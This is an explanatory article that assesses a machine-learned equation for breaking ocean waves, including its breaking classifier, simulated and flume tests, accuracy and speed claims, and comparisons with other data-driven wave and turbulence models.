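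Under an older criterion, a wave breaks only when the water moves faster than the crest, which means a ratio above 1. Barthelemy and colleagues found their threshold by studying how energy flows into the crest. At the surface, where the pressure is constant, energy travels with the water, so the water's speed relative to the crest determines how quickly energy reaches it. Beyond the threshold, the crest receives more energy than it can hold without breaking. The ratio then continues to rise, and waves crossed the threshold up to a fifth of a wave period before they broke.

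To find the threshold, the researchers increased the movement of a simulated wave paddle in small steps until a wave group just broke. The table shows one such series in deep water. Crest steepness here is π times the crest's height divided by the length of the part of the wave above still water, which equals kA for a simple regular wave.

| Paddle amplitude, in wavelengths | Crest steepness | Water speed / crest speed | Did it break? |
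|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2562 | 0.498 | 0.631 | No |
| 0.2577 | 0.509 | 0.841 | No |
| 0.2592 | 0.520 | 0.860 | Yes |
| 0.2602 | 0.545 | 1.015 | Yes |
| 0.2612 | 0.500 | 1.128 | Yes |
| 0.2617 | 0.466 | 1.059 | Yes |

Unlike steepness, the speed ratio separates crests that break from those that don't. A crest with a steepness of 0.509 did not break, while one with a steepness of 0.466 did. Barthelemy and colleagues found the same threshold for wave groups of different lengths, for water between a fifth of a wavelength and a full wavelength deep, and for one set of groups that converged from the sides. They studied only weak breaking, because larger paddle movements made the waves break at the paddle.

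Tank experiments are consistent with the simulations. *Breaking for 2D and 3D gravity wave groups*, a thesis, reports water speeds measured from thermal images of the surface and crest speeds measured with a row of closely spaced gauges. The threshold was 0.835, with an uncertainty of 0.020 for each measurement, and wind had very little effect on it. *Wave breaking onset of two-dimensional wave groups in uniform intermediate depth water* (2017) gives the same value for shallower water. *A unified breaking onset criterion for surface gravity water waves* (2019) extended the tests to simulated waves running up a beach and over a submerged bar, and found that several criteria based on wave shape were less reliable.

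The speed ratio is harder to measure than a slope because it requires the crest's actual speed. Textbook formulas for wave speed are not accurate enough, because crests slow down before they break. In the flume wave, a crest moving at 1.50 metres per second reaches the threshold when its water moves at about 1.28 metres per second. Dividing by the gentle-wave speed of 1.87 metres per second would give a ratio of only 0.68, and the crest would appear to be below the threshold.

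The speed ratio also predicts only whether a particular crest will break, while a program that switches between two equations must identify which points are breaking and for how long. After a crest has folded and splashed, it may no longer have one clear peak to follow, but the classifier can still be calculated at every point of the single-valued surface. Tang and colleagues compared their threshold with Stokes's slope but not with the speed ratio, so it is unclear whether the threshold or the ratio would give the better warning.

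### The check on 149 wave groups

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could predict if a wave group would break at all. They took the classifier's highest value for each of 149 simulated groups from the 2023 study led by McAllister. The threshold separated the groups that broke from those that did not.

These simulations came from a potential-flow program that uses marker points, so they end when a folding crest touches the water ahead. The wave groups had a mix of frequencies based on measurements of growing waves in the North Sea, which differed from the mix in the training data.

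| | Training groups | McAllister's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 45, each run five times | 149 |
| Fluids simulated | Air and water | Water only |
| Viscosity and surface tension | Included | Left out |
| Range of frequencies | Bell-shaped | North Sea type, from broad to sharply peaked |
| Peak period | 1 to 2 s | 1.1 to 1.4 s |
| Steepness, kA | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Outcome | All broke | Some broke |

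The test shows that the threshold works for steeper groups and with another computer model. It does not test the scaling to larger waves, because the peak periods lie within the training range.

The separation is also fairly easy to achieve. When a crest overturns, its front face becomes vertical and its slope grows without limit, so almost any formula that contains the slope will eventually reach a high value. Staying below 2.5 for steep groups that do not break is harder. In McAllister's study, a slope of 0.58 already separated the breaking waves from the others, so the new formula was not needed to sort them. A harder test would compare how early each criterion gives a correct warning, or how accurately it marks the breaking points within a wave.

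### Joining the two equations

The complete model calculates ηt from both equations and mixes the results:

ηt = (1 − ε)(−uηx + w) + ε(−(g/ωp)ηx − (ωp/π)Bηx)

The number ε is 0 where the wave is not breaking, 1 where it is fully breaking, and between 0 and 1 near the edges of the breaking region. Suppose that at one point the non-breaking condition gives a rise of 0.70 metres per second and the breaking equation gives 0.60. If ε is 0.25, the surface rises at 0.675 metres per second.

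To find ε at a point, the program starts with the classifier's value there and smooths the boundary with a moving average. It also checks the three previous time steps for breaking that could have travelled to the point since then. Waves of different frequencies travel at different speeds, so the program follows enough of them to cover 95% of the group's energy. It then combines the results, each a number r between 0 and 1:

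ε = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

If one result is 0.5, another is 0.2 and the rest are zero, ε is 0.6. If any result is 1, ε is 1.

Tang and colleagues added this memory because breaking affects the surface ahead of where it started, and because frequent switching between the equations made the calculation unstable. The memory lasts three steps. At 320 steps per peak period, that is 11 thousandths of a second for the flume wave, during which a wave at the peak frequency travels about two centimetres, or 1% of its wavelength. This can stop the model from switching rapidly between equations, but it cannot keep a point in the breaking region for long after the classifier's value has dropped.

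At each step, the program uses the same fourth-order Runge–Kutta method as before to move the surface forward in time. The team found that the exact edges of the breaking region had little effect on the resulting profile. This makes the model less sensitive to the classifier's mistakes, but it also makes an accurate profile weak evidence that the classifier found the right region.

### The missing velocities

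The combined model cannot yet run on its own, because it predicts only the surface elevation. The non-breaking condition also needs u and w, and the classifier needs ux. In the preprint, all of these came from the two-phase simulation of the same wave, so the team had to run that slower simulation first.

The supplied velocities also give the model information about the correct answer. Outside the breaking region, they keep the surface moving much as it did in the original simulation, so a good match there is weak evidence of how the model would perform if it had to calculate the velocities itself.

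An ordinary potential-flow program relies on the pressure condition to calculate velocities. A breaking model would need a version of that condition that still works after the crest has folded. Linear theory can estimate ux from the slope, as the team did when they compared the model with waves in the flume. The classifier then simply tests whether the slope is above 0.63, and the model still lacks u and w.

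Tang's slides show a plan for a more complete simulation. A map of the breaking region determines which equation is used for the surface, and a separate equation gives the rate of change of u. The equation for u has the same terms as the standard pressure condition for non-breaking waves written in terms of velocity, but three of the signs differ. It therefore appears to come from existing theory rather than from the breaking-wave data. The plan is in the part of the slides dated November 2023, and the part dated June 2025 still describes the model as "in-progress".

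## How well did the equation do in tests?

Tang and colleagues tested the breaking equation on simulated waves that the search had not used, on a wave from another computer model, and on two real wave groups in the flume at Imperial. For the simulated waves, it predicted the rate of change of the surface better than the non-breaking condition did. In the flume, it reproduced the motion of the bulk of the water but not the splashes. They published an error figure only for the first test. All the waves were small enough for a laboratory.

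### Simulated waves held out of the search

The held-out waves came from the same database as the training data. The team compared the true ηt at points in the breaking region with the values from the breaking equation and the non-breaking condition. They reported that the breaking equation was over 45% more accurate "for all the test cases".

This wording suggests that the team set aside whole wave groups for testing and that the improvement was at least 45% in each. Setting aside whole groups is the right method because neighbouring points are only four millimetres apart and nearly identical. A formula tested on points scattered among its training points could do well and still fail on a new wave. The team did not publish how many groups they set aside or how they measured accuracy.

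The non-breaking condition was bound to do badly in this test because the team defined the breaking region to contain only points where this condition is wrong by more than 5% of the largest ηt. For example, two formulas, A and B, could each be wrong by 10 centimetres per second at half of the points and by 30 at the other half, with A doing badly exactly where B does well. They are equally good overall, but if they are tested only where A is wrong by more than 20, B's error will be a third of A's.

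Testing the equation in the breaking region still makes sense, because a model would use it there. But part of the 45% probably comes from how the team chose the points, and a comparison with another simple formula, such as the first term of the breaking equation alone, would be more informative. In the simulated groups, the second term changes ηt by only 5% to 8%, so the first term probably provides most of the improvement. The team did not publish the accuracy of the first term alone, so it is unclear how much the second term helps.

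### The earlier figure of 91%

Tang's slides give a larger number for an earlier version of the equation, which removed "over 91% of the residual", the difference between the true ηt and the value from the formula. Tang measured the residual by the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences.

An improvement looks larger when measured by squared error than by typical error, which is the square root of the squared error. If the squared error falls by 91%, to 9% of its earlier value, the typical error falls to 30% of its earlier value, a drop of 70%. The table converts both published figures, with two rows for the 45% because the preprint does not define that figure.

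| Published figure | Fall in squared error | Fall in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 91%, from the slides | 91% | 70% |
| 45%, if it refers to the typical error | 70% | 45% |
| 45%, if it refers to the squared error | 45% | 26% |

The squared error also depends heavily on the worst points. If a formula is wrong by 2 metres per second at one point and by 0.1 at 99 others, that one point contributes 80% of the squared error, and a new formula could remove that 80% by correcting only that point. Breaking waves have points like this wherever the tip of a jet passes.

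Even after conversion, the two figures describe different tests. The 91% belongs to the early PySR version with the fixed number and may come from a different set of waves. It probably comes from waves that the search had used, because Tang reported a significant reduction in the error on a separate slide about the test data but gave no percentage there. The lower figure therefore does not mean that the final equation is worse, and it is the better guide to how well the equation will do on new waves of the same kind.

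### A wave from another program

The team next tested the equation on a breaking wave from the 2023 study that McAllister led. They calculated ηt along the wave at one moment, before the falling crest touched the water ahead. In the breaking region, the breaking equation came much closer to the true ηt than the non-breaking condition did. Tang and colleagues called this strong evidence that the equation is not "a solution by coincidence", but they gave no error figure. They used all 149 groups from McAllister's study to check the classifier, but showed this comparison for only one.

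The result is surprising, because McAllister's program moves marker points on the surface with the water, which is exactly what the non-breaking condition describes. Wherever the surface has one height at each position, the condition should match the true ηt, so no other formula can do better. It can fail only where the crest has folded or where numerical errors are large, as they can be on a nearly vertical front. The test therefore suggests that the breaking equation moves a folded or nearly vertical front at about the right speed, but not that it is better for steep waves in general.

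Because this test used a different program and mix of frequencies, it is a useful check that the equation is not tied to Basilisk. But McAllister's program has to stop when the crest touches the water, so the test leaves out the splash and turbulence that follow.

### The experiment at Imperial College

The flume experiment was the only test against real water and the only published comparison in which the equation was used to move a breaking wave forward step by step, so errors could build up.

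The flume is 27 metres long and 30 centimetres wide, with water 0.7 metres deep. A second paddle and a slope at the opposite end from the wave paddle absorb each wave group. In trials with regular waves, they reflected less than about 3%. Three cameras took 20 pictures per second through the glass side. Together they covered more than four metres, and each pixel covered less than a millimetre.

The team used two wave groups. The depth effects in the table come from figures that Cao gives for waves of the same periods in the same flume, and the wavelengths are calculated from those figures.

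| | 1.2-second group | 1.3-second group |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal amplitude | 83 mm | 90 mm |
| Wavelength | 2.17 m | 2.49 m |
| Depth × wavenumber | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Deep-water speed, g/ωp | 1.87 m/s | 2.03 m/s |
| Change in speed because of the depth | −3.6% | −5.8% |
| Change in speed from the second term | +7% | +7% |

The cameras recorded the line where the water met the glass. On smooth parts of the wave, a program found this line by locating the sharpest change in brightness. It could not follow overturning crests, bubbles and splashes, so people traced the surface there by hand in every picture, following the boundary between the air and the mixture of air and water below. The measurements are therefore least certain in the breaking region, where the team needed them to judge the equation.

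The team used the slope of the surface to identify the breaking region. They applied the breaking equation inside this region and used the measured surface everywhere else. They therefore did not use the non-breaking condition, which handles the rest of the wave in the full model. The model takes about 13 steps between pictures, so the team must have filled in the measured surface for those steps.

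For the 1.2-second group, Tang and colleagues compared the predicted and measured profiles at the start and after 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5 seconds. They reported excellent agreement as the wave began to break. Once it began to splash, the model followed the water's overall movement but missed the splashes. They had expected this, because the training data contained few splashes. For the 1.3-second group, they published maps of the surface height over space and time, and reported that the prediction compared well with the measurements. They gave no error figure for either group, so the agreement is a judgement by eye.

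The result addresses one doubt about the training data, which is that turbulence is distorted in a two-dimensional flow. Turbulence in the flume was three-dimensional, so if the distortion had badly affected the predicted position of the surface, the prediction should have visibly differed from the surface in the flume.

### How demanding was the flume test?

The prediction was easier because the surface on both sides was already known from measurements. In the flume, the classifier marked only slopes above 0.63. A front this steep that drops 15 centimetres is at most 24 centimetres wide, about a ninth of the wavelength. The model's smoothing and its use of earlier steps widen the marked region, and splashes can add other steep places, but the equation probably still had to predict only a small part of each wave.

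The comparison for the 1.2-second group also lasted only half a second, less than half a wave period. The next table shows how far the front would move in that time at different speeds.

| Basis | Speed | Distance in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| First term, corrected for depth | 1.81 m/s | 90 cm |
| First term, deep water | 1.87 m/s | 94 cm |
| Both terms, deep water | 2.01 m/s | 101 cm |
| Typical crest as it starts to break | 1.50 m/s | 75 cm |

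The second term moves the front only seven centimetres further, or 3% of a wavelength. That difference would be hard to see on a plot of a whole wave, particularly where someone had drawn the measured surface by hand. An error of 25 centimetres should be easy to see, so the good match suggests that the front moved faster than a typical crest at the start of breaking, but it is little evidence for or against the second term.

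The depth of the water makes the second term even harder to check. Water counts as deep when its depth times the wavenumber is at least about 3.1, but the values in the flume were 2.0 and 1.8. If the team used the deep-water form of the equation, its first term gave a speed 3% to 4% too high for the 1.2-second group and almost 6% too high for the 1.3-second group, where the error is nearly as large as the whole second term.

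Both groups may also have been among the weakest breakers available. Cao, who co-authored the preprint, lists a series of experiments from 2021 in the same flume with the same periods and frequency mixes. In that series, the 1.2-second groups broke at amplitudes from 83 to 117 millimetres and the 1.3-second groups from 90 to 130 millimetres. The two amplitudes in the preprint are the lowest in each range. If the waves came from this series, the team tested the equation on the weakest breakers in it, although these did overturn enough to splash.

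The flume test also could not show how the equation changes with the size of the wave. The factor in the second term, ωp/π, is 1.67 per second for the 1.2-second group and 1.54 for the 1.3-second group. The older version in the slides used a fixed 1.62 there and would have given almost the same result for both. No wave in any of the published tests had a peak period above two seconds.

Existing experiments could provide a better check. In 2020, researchers at Imperial filmed breaking waves in the same flume at 52 pictures per second, with wave periods from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds. Over this range, ωp/π falls from 2.0 to 1.25 per second, so a fixed number in its place would be clearly wrong at both ends. The depth slows waves with a period of 1.0 seconds by less than 1%, but the longest waves would need a correction of about 14%. The series also included plunging breakers, which would test the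 equation outside the gentle breaking that dominates its training data.

### Is it really thousands of times faster?

Tang's slides compare two minutes for the model with 3,250 core-hours. On a desktop with eight cores, two minutes would be about 0.27 core-hours, so the model would need about 12,000 times less computing. The comparison is under the heading "Preliminary Results", in a list of aims for a model still in development.

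The 3,250 core-hours probably refer to one two-dimensional wave. Tang says such a wave takes three days on a cluster, which would be about 3,250 core-hours on 45 cores. At that rate, the 225 simulations behind the equation would have needed about 730,000 core-hours. Users of the finished equation would not have to repeat those simulations.

Two minutes is more than enough to calculate the surface from the breaking equation. Following a wave for two periods takes 640 steps, and the program calculates the equation's right-hand side four times per step. With 1,000 points along the surface, that is about 2.6 million small calculations, which an ordinary desktop can do in seconds. The rest of the time might be spent calculating the water's velocities, since the slides also show a plan for that.

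The model in the preprint does not yet save this time, because it takes its velocities from a two-phase simulation of the same wave. Predicting a new wave this way would take 3,250 core-hours plus the two minutes. The flume test needed no such simulation, but it did need the measured surface around the breaking region. Both tests therefore relied on already knowing most of what the wave did.

If the team can add a fast way to calculate the velocities, the equation could realistically need much less computing time than two-phase simulation. Much of that reduction would come from calculating only the surface, which potential-flow models with artificial damping already do. To improve on them, the new equation would have to be more accurate at a similar speed, or more reliable in strong breaking. Tang and colleagues did not publish a comparison with those models, so their tests do not show whether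 an engineer who already uses an eddy-viscosity model would gain by switching.

### Replication and criticism

No independent team appears to have repeated the search or tested the equation on its own waves, and no criticism of the equation appears to have been published. The group that found the equation ran every test described above, and members of that group also supplied the flume measurements and the wave from the other program.

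The equation in Tang's paper with Hao Xu, *Generative discovery of partial differential equations by learning from math handbooks* (2025), comes from real experimental data, but it describes steep waves that are still approaching breaking, so the paper is not a replication.

Repeating the whole study would take a lot of computing time. Tang and colleagues direct readers to the public code for DISCOVER, but the preprint doesn't link to the database of breaking waves, so another team would have to simulate the waves again.

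Testing the finished equation takes much less computing because it needs only a few new waves. For example, another team could simulate a single breaking wave with a peak period of eight seconds and measure how fast its front moves. If the wave group has a steepness of 0.19, the breaking equation gives a speed of about 13.2 metres per second, while the older version with the fixed number gives about 17.3. A simulation of that size could not resolve the smallest eddies and bubbles, but it would only need to be accurate enough to tell apart two speeds that differ by about 30%.

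## How does it compare with other machine-learned wave equations?

Tang's paper with Hao Xu, *Generative discovery of partial differential equations by learning from math handbooks*, appeared in Nature Communications on 21 November 2025, according to Times Higher Education. Chen, Cao and Callaghan, from the breaking-equation team, were also co-authors. The equation in the paper came from a search program called EqGPT. EqGPT has the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but the team trained it on equations instead of ordinary text.

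### Learning from a mathematics book

DISCOVER, the program used to find the breaking equation, starts with no knowledge of which terms usually occur together. Xu and colleagues gave EqGPT this knowledge by training it on 221 equation structures copied from a textbook on nonlinear partial differential equations. They left out the coefficients and split the structures into 56 distinct symbols, such as u, uxx, + and ×. The order of the terms in a sum does not matter, so they wrote each equation in 32 ways, which gave 7,072 training "sentences".

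EqGPT learns to predict the next symbol in an equation, as a language model learns to predict the next word. Like DISCOVER, it writes equations one symbol at a time, but it draws one symbol in five completely at random from the valid ones to add variety. Quantities and operators must alternate, and the program blocks symbols that do not suit the data, such as a sideways slope when all the waves travel along one line.

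The program writes 400 equations per round and compares them with the data. Measurements are noisy, and calculating a slope from noisy heights makes the noise worse. A separate neural network therefore first fits a smooth surface to the measurements, and the program takes the slopes and higher derivatives from that surface. It then finds the best coefficients for each equation and calculates a score:

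Score = (1 − α log₁₀N) × R²

Here, N is the number of terms, R² measures how well the equation fits (1 is perfect), and α sets the penalty for length. With α at 0.2, an equation with four terms and an R² of 0.95 scores 0.84. A two-term equation would match that score with an R² of only 0.89.

The ten best equations become extra training material, which makes similar equations more likely in the next round. After five rounds, the method selects the equation with the highest score. Each round takes 10 to 30 seconds on one computer.

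Xu and colleagues tested EqGPT on eight known equations, after removing each one from the training set. It recovered most of them even from very noisy data. DISCOVER needed nearly 20 minutes for one of these equations, while EqGPT typically took tens of seconds. However, training on known equations can limit EqGPT's search, because it starts out favouring combinations of terms that mathematicians have already written down.

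### The equation from the tank

For the wave study, the team used 12 experiments in the flume at Imperial, which varied in wave period, height and mix of frequencies. Columns blocked parts of the cameras' view. The team used only the pictures taken before breaking began, which gave about 4.6 million measurements of the surface. They divided all lengths by the wavelength and all times by the peak period, so that one equation could describe waves of different sizes.

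The equation with the best average score over the 12 experiments was:

ηt = c₁ηx + c₂ηxxx + c₃(η²)xxx

The first term moves the wave forward, like the first term of the breaking equation. The second term contains the third derivative and makes long and short waves travel at different speeds. It also appears in the Korteweg–de Vries equation. The third term contains the square of the surface elevation. Squaring a smooth wave produces a wave with half the wavelength, so this term adds shorter components, which can sharpen the crests.

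The third term already appeared in the textbook's chapter on compactons, solitary humps that end abruptly instead of fading away. Its use for water waves approaching breaking is new. The review *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) describes the result as a step from recovering known equations to real discovery.

Xu and colleagues link the third term to earlier findings that breaking waves carry more energy at high frequencies, but all three terms can also describe ordinary steep waves. The article's supplement lists the coefficients, which differ slightly between experiments. If they are instead chosen to match wave theory, with c₁ = −1.25 and c₂ = −0.0063, the main wave travels at the correct deep-water speed and the group correctly travels at half that speed. With c₃ at about 0.03, the equation also produces the second harmonic that gives a steep regular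 wave its sharp crest. A search on data from waves that never break would show whether the third term is related to breaking.

Xu and colleagues also used the equation to compute how the surface changes over time, and reported that the result closely matched the measurements. All 12 experiments had contributed to the score used to select the equation, so the comparison did not test it on new waves.

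### Do the two equations conflict?

The breaking equation becomes simpler in the units that Xu and colleagues used. In deep water, with lengths in wavelengths and times in peak periods, it is:

ηt = −ηx − 2Bηx

The table sets the two equations side by side.

| | Breaking equation | EqGPT's equation |
|---|---|---|
| Terms after the first | −2Bηx | c₂ηxxx + c₃(η²)xxx |
| Stage | During breaking | Before breaking starts |
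| Data | 45 simulated wave groups | 12 tank experiments |
| Data points | Over 300,000 | About 4.6 million |
| Coefficients | The same for every wave | Slightly different in each experiment |
| Short and long waves | Same speed | Different speeds |
| Total amount of water | Nearly constant | Exactly constant |

EqGPT's equation exactly conserves water because each of its terms is the slope of some quantity, so the water that leaves one stretch of the tank enters the next.

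The equations do not contradict each other, because they describe different stages. Before the crest folds over, EqGPT's equation is a shortcut for the non-breaking condition and needs only the shape of the surface. The breaking equation applies after that. It has no term for different wave speeds, which suits a front that stays steep.

A program could use EqGPT's equation outside the breaking region and the breaking equation inside it. The program would not need the water velocities that the current breaking model takes from a two-phase simulation, but it would still need a way to choose EqGPT's coefficients for a new wave. Neither paper tests this combination.

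### More than one formula can fit

The different stages only partly explain why the equations differ, because the researchers also gave the two programs different terms to work with. DISCOVER had no third derivatives to choose from. EqGPT worked from the surface elevation alone, and its textbook symbols do not appear to include the envelope B, so it probably could not have found the breaking equation.

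Even with the same candidate terms, more than one equation may fit the data. In a single smooth wave, the third derivative is a constant multiple of the slope (ηxxx = −39.5ηx, with length measured in wavelengths). A program can therefore replace one with the other, or mix them, and fit the wave equally well. The next table shows three equations that move such a wave identically and differ only for a second wave that is one-sixth shorter.

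| Equation | Speed of the main wave | Speed of the shorter wave |
|---|---|---|
| ηt = −ηx | 100% | 100% |
| ηt = 0.0253ηxxx | 100% | 144% |
| ηt = −1.25ηx − 0.0063ηxxx | 100% | 89% |
| Real deep water | 100% | 91% |

Data with a wide range of wavelengths can rule out the first two equations. The third is a good approximation near the main wavelength, but it fails for much shorter waves. It predicts that waves less than about 45% as long as the main wave would travel backwards. Several other formulas could match the real speeds just as well over a limited range of wavelengths, and the choice between them would then depend on the penalty on formula length.

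Researchers could publish the scores of the runners-up to show how strongly the data support an equation. This would be easy for EqGPT, which keeps its ten best equations. A stronger check would be to run both programs on the same waves with the same candidate terms, including third derivatives and the envelope. If they still returned different equations with similar errors, the exact terms would depend more on the search method than on the physics of the waves.

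### Correcting a known equation with a network

In earlier work, Eeltink, Branger and colleagues kept an established wave equation and trained a neural network to correct its errors (*Nonlinear wave evolution with data-driven breaking*, 2022). The equation they used, the modified nonlinear Schrödinger equation, predicts how the envelope of a wave group changes in deep water. It needs little computing time but leaves out breaking.

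The team measured waves in tanks in Marseille and Sydney. In Marseille, 12 gauges along a 40-metre tank recorded 258 regular wave trains and 180 focused wave groups. The regular trains had small variations in height, which can grow until a wave breaks. The Sydney experiments used random waves, which are closer to a real sea. For each stretch of tank, the researchers predicted the envelope with the wave equation and trained the network to turn that prediction into the measured envelope. A second network did the same for the energy at each frequency.

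The networks have a form of memory, so signs that a wave is steepening can affect the correction further along the tank. They also receive the wave equation's prediction for the whole stretch at once, so the correction at one place can depend on what the equation predicts further on.

In one focused wave group, breaking suddenly removed about 30% of the energy. The wave equation alone missed this loss, but the corrected version reproduced it, along with the downshift, a lasting move of energy towards lower frequencies after breaking. On test waves the networks had not seen, the correction reduced the squared error in the envelope by about a factor of ten, so the typical error fell by about two-thirds. The method also worked on focused waves from a much larger tank in Shanghai.

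However, Eeltink and colleagues had to train separate networks for different kinds of wave. Over a long stretch of tank, the effects of breaking mix with the ordinary changes in the wave group, so the networks learn both together. A network trained on focused groups could not correct regular wave trains.

In *A machine learning architecture for including wave breaking in envelope-type wave models* (2024), Liu, Eeltink and colleagues addressed this problem by correcting the wave equation after every short time step. The team included Thomas Adcock, who later co-authored the breaking-equation preprint. Their network detects local features of the envelope, so it can work on a stretch of sea of any length. Although they trained it only on focused wave groups, it could also capture breaking in random waves and regular wave trains.

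The training data came from an older breaking model, not from real waves. That model assumed that a crest travels at 80% of the normal wave speed, and it removed energy when the water speed at the crest exceeded 0.855 of the crest speed. The network's success therefore shows that it can imitate a formula people had already written. Liu and colleagues hoped eventually to train it on detailed simulations or measurements.

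They also examined how the trained network worked. One part appeared to detect breaking and another to calculate what happens next. Tang and colleagues made the same division by hand, using a classifier and a separate equation.

### What a formula gains and loses

Given the wave envelope at one end of a tank, the network-corrected wave equation of Eeltink and colleagues can predict the envelope along the rest of the tank, including the energy loss, without a two-phase simulation. The breaking equation cannot yet do this. But an envelope shows only how high the waves are in each part of a group, not the shape of a breaking front.

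A formula is much easier to examine than a neural network. The breaking equation has two coefficients, while each network in the 2022 study has about 370,000 adjustable numbers by the usual count. A reader can see from the equation's terms alone that it doesn't account for energy loss, but finding a similar fault in a network means running it on many waves and looking for patterns.

A formula can also be easier to apply to larger waves, because its units show how each term should change with size. A network can have the same advantage if its inputs have no units. Eeltink and colleagues scaled their data in this way, and the Shanghai test supports their choice. Neither method is guaranteed to be correct far outside the training data, because a short formula leaves out effects that were small in the training waves, and a network may respond unpredictably to waves unlike those it was trained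 on.

### A formula for rogue waves

Researchers can also train a neural network first and then turn it into a formula. *Machine-guided discovery of a real-world rogue wave model* (Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum, 2023) does this for rogue waves, which it defines as waves more than twice the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. The formula predicts the chance of such a wave, not the motion of the water.

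The data covered 1.4 billion waves from 158 buoys off the United States and its overseas territories. The team trained 24 networks on different combinations of sea conditions and chose one with five inputs. They then used PySR to search for a formula that imitated it. PySR returned a list, from which they chose by hand. They required the formula to contain all five inputs and at least two terms with steepness, because they expected steepness to act in more than one way. The result was:

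P = exp(−12 + 3.8r − ½ ln σθ + 66ε² − √ε + 0.23ε/(Dσf))

r measures how closely the heights of crests match the depths of neighbouring troughs, σθ is the spread of wave directions in radians, and ε is the steepness of the sea. D is the depth divided by the wavelength, and σf describes the range of frequencies. For a gentle swell with r = 0.88, σθ = 0.23, ε = 0.008, D = 0.6 and σf = 0.14, the chance that any one wave is a rogue wave is about 1 in 2,900. If r falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the chance drops to about 1 in 12,000.

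The part with r closely matches existing theory. An older formula gives the exponent as −16/(1 + r), which is about −12 + 4r when r is close to 1. The search found −12 + 3.8r from the data without being given that formula.

Häfner and colleagues tested their formula on data from buoys left out of the training. It predicted rogue waves better than existing theories in every type of sea they compared except one, which occurs in shallow water. The network that the formula simplifies was slightly more accurate in every type.

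Having a formula also made a fault easy to find. As the spread of directions shrinks to zero, −½ ln σθ grows without limit, so the formula would eventually give a probability above 1. The buoys had not recorded seas with such a narrow spread, but waves in a flume all travel in one direction. The team suggested replacing the term with (1 − σθ)/(1 + σθ), which gives similar values for real seas and stays finite. They also warned that the −√ε term might come from the buoys' sensors instead of the waves.

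The rogue-wave formula has much stronger evidence from the real sea than the breaking equation does, including published scores comparing it with rival theories. But several of its terms still have no derivation, and the researchers who developed it suspected that the last term was incomplete.

### An equation that people also derived by hand

Researchers at the University of Chicago found an equation for turbulence. Models of the atmosphere and ocean cannot calculate every small eddy, so they need a rule, called a closure, for how the small eddies affect the large ones. The university's *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question* describes how Karan Jakhar, Yifei Guan and Pedram Hassanzadeh found this closure, which they published in February 2026.

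Their first search produced an equation that was close but not accurate enough. The researchers found that it did not properly account for the flow of energy between small and large eddies. They added this requirement to the search, and the new equation correctly simulated complex flows, including rare events such as strong cyclones, with much less computing than a traditional model. The team then derived the same equation by hand. Hassanzadeh said the AI result had given them confidence that "pages and pages of calculations are worth trying".

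The failed first search is relevant to breaking waves. DISCOVER's score did not include energy or the total amount of water, and the breaking equation is weak on both. Tang and colleagues could repeat the search with a penalty for errors in either, but they would also need to decide how to measure energy from a simplified surface.

A derivation by hand shows which assumptions lead to an equation, and so where it should stop working. It can also determine the coefficients and estimate the size of the terms left out. When several formulas fit the data about equally well, a derivation gives a reason to prefer one. The equation still needs testing, because the assumptions may be wrong, and people who already know the equation may choose assumptions that lead to it.

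Sometimes only part of a learned equation matches theory. *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* (2026) reports that the leading term of an equation learned from ocean simulations was the same as one in an existing theoretical model. According to the paper, the learned equation was more accurate than the full theoretical model because it left out another of the model's terms, which added small-scale noise.

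The breaking equation is in a similar position, since its first term follows from ordinary wave theory but nobody has published a derivation of the second. A derivation could show whether the factor is really 1/π, whether the term should depend on the envelope, and how the term changes in shallower water. The second term would be harder to derive than the first because the derivation could not rely on potential flow.

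## What could the equation be used for, and what stands in the way?

Tang's slides list offshore wind farms, wave-energy converters, floating solar panels, storms, beaches and the carbon cycle as reasons to study breaking waves. The breaking equation gives the height of the water surface along a vertical slice through a wave, but most of these uses depend on other quantities.

| User | Main quantity needed | What the breaking equation gives |
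|---|---|---|
| Designer of a turbine foundation or wave-energy device | Speed and acceleration of the water, from the surface down | Speed of the advancing front |
| Designer of a platform deck | Highest level that water reaches, including jets | A crest that keeps the height it had when breaking began |
| Wave forecaster | Energy lost to breaking, averaged over many waves | No energy loss |
| Climate scientist | Amount of air, gas and spray exchanged | Nothing |
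| Coastal engineer | Place and strength of breaking in shallow water | A first term that can allow for depth, and a second that cannot |

### Forces on offshore structures

In *Three-dimensional wave breaking* (2024), McAllister, Draycott and colleagues describe breaking waves as the most severe load on offshore structures. Engineers usually calculate the force on a vertical pile by dividing the pile into short lengths and adding up two forces on each. One is drag, which grows with the square of the water's speed, and the other depends on the water's acceleration.

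Both parts require velocities well below the surface. In the eight-second example wave, water 16 metres down still moves at about 37% of the surface speed. The breaking equation contains no water velocities, and the combined model takes them from a two-phase simulation.

A steep front also causes a brief slamming force when it strikes a pile, roughly proportional to the square of its arrival speed. Some design formulas use the speed of the wave, and the breaking equation gives a speed. For the flume wave it is 2.01 metres per second, while a typical crest moves at 1.50 metres per second as it starts to break. The higher speed gives a force about 80% larger. A designer would have to know which speed applies, which the published tests do not show.

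The equation also adds little for the designer of a platform deck, who needs to know only whether water will reach the deck. It moves a crest forward without changing its height, so the height has to come from whatever model was used before breaking. The training data left out most of the splashes that rise above the crest.

Tang and colleagues propose a more modest aid for designers, a measure of breaking strength (how violently a wave breaks) that requires only the shape of the surface. They say the existing measures require velocities throughout the water, which take a lot of computing to obtain. They want to use their search methods to find a formula for the new measure, and expect it to improve predictions of impact forces on offshore structures and renewable energy devices.

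The team could probably start from its existing two-phase simulations, calculate the strength of each breaker in the usual way, and then search for a surface formula that gives the same number. But if each breaking event has only one strength, the 45 wave groups provide only about 45 separate examples, and many short formulas could fit so few numbers by chance. Also, most of these waves were spilling breakers, while the largest impact forces usually come from plunging ones.

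### Forecasting the sea

The models that forecast waves across an ocean do not contain individual waves. WAVEWATCH III, developed by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is a widely used example. It divides the sea into cells and stores a wave spectrum for each, meaning the amount of energy at every frequency and in every direction. For each frequency and direction, the model calculates:

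change in energy = energy arriving − energy leaving + energy from the wind + exchange with other waves − energy lost to breaking

The last term is an average over all the waves in the cell. The breaking equation has no term for energy loss, so it cannot supply this average. It also cannot run inside such a model, because it needs the slope of the surface at each point, and a spectrum doesn't record where the crests are.

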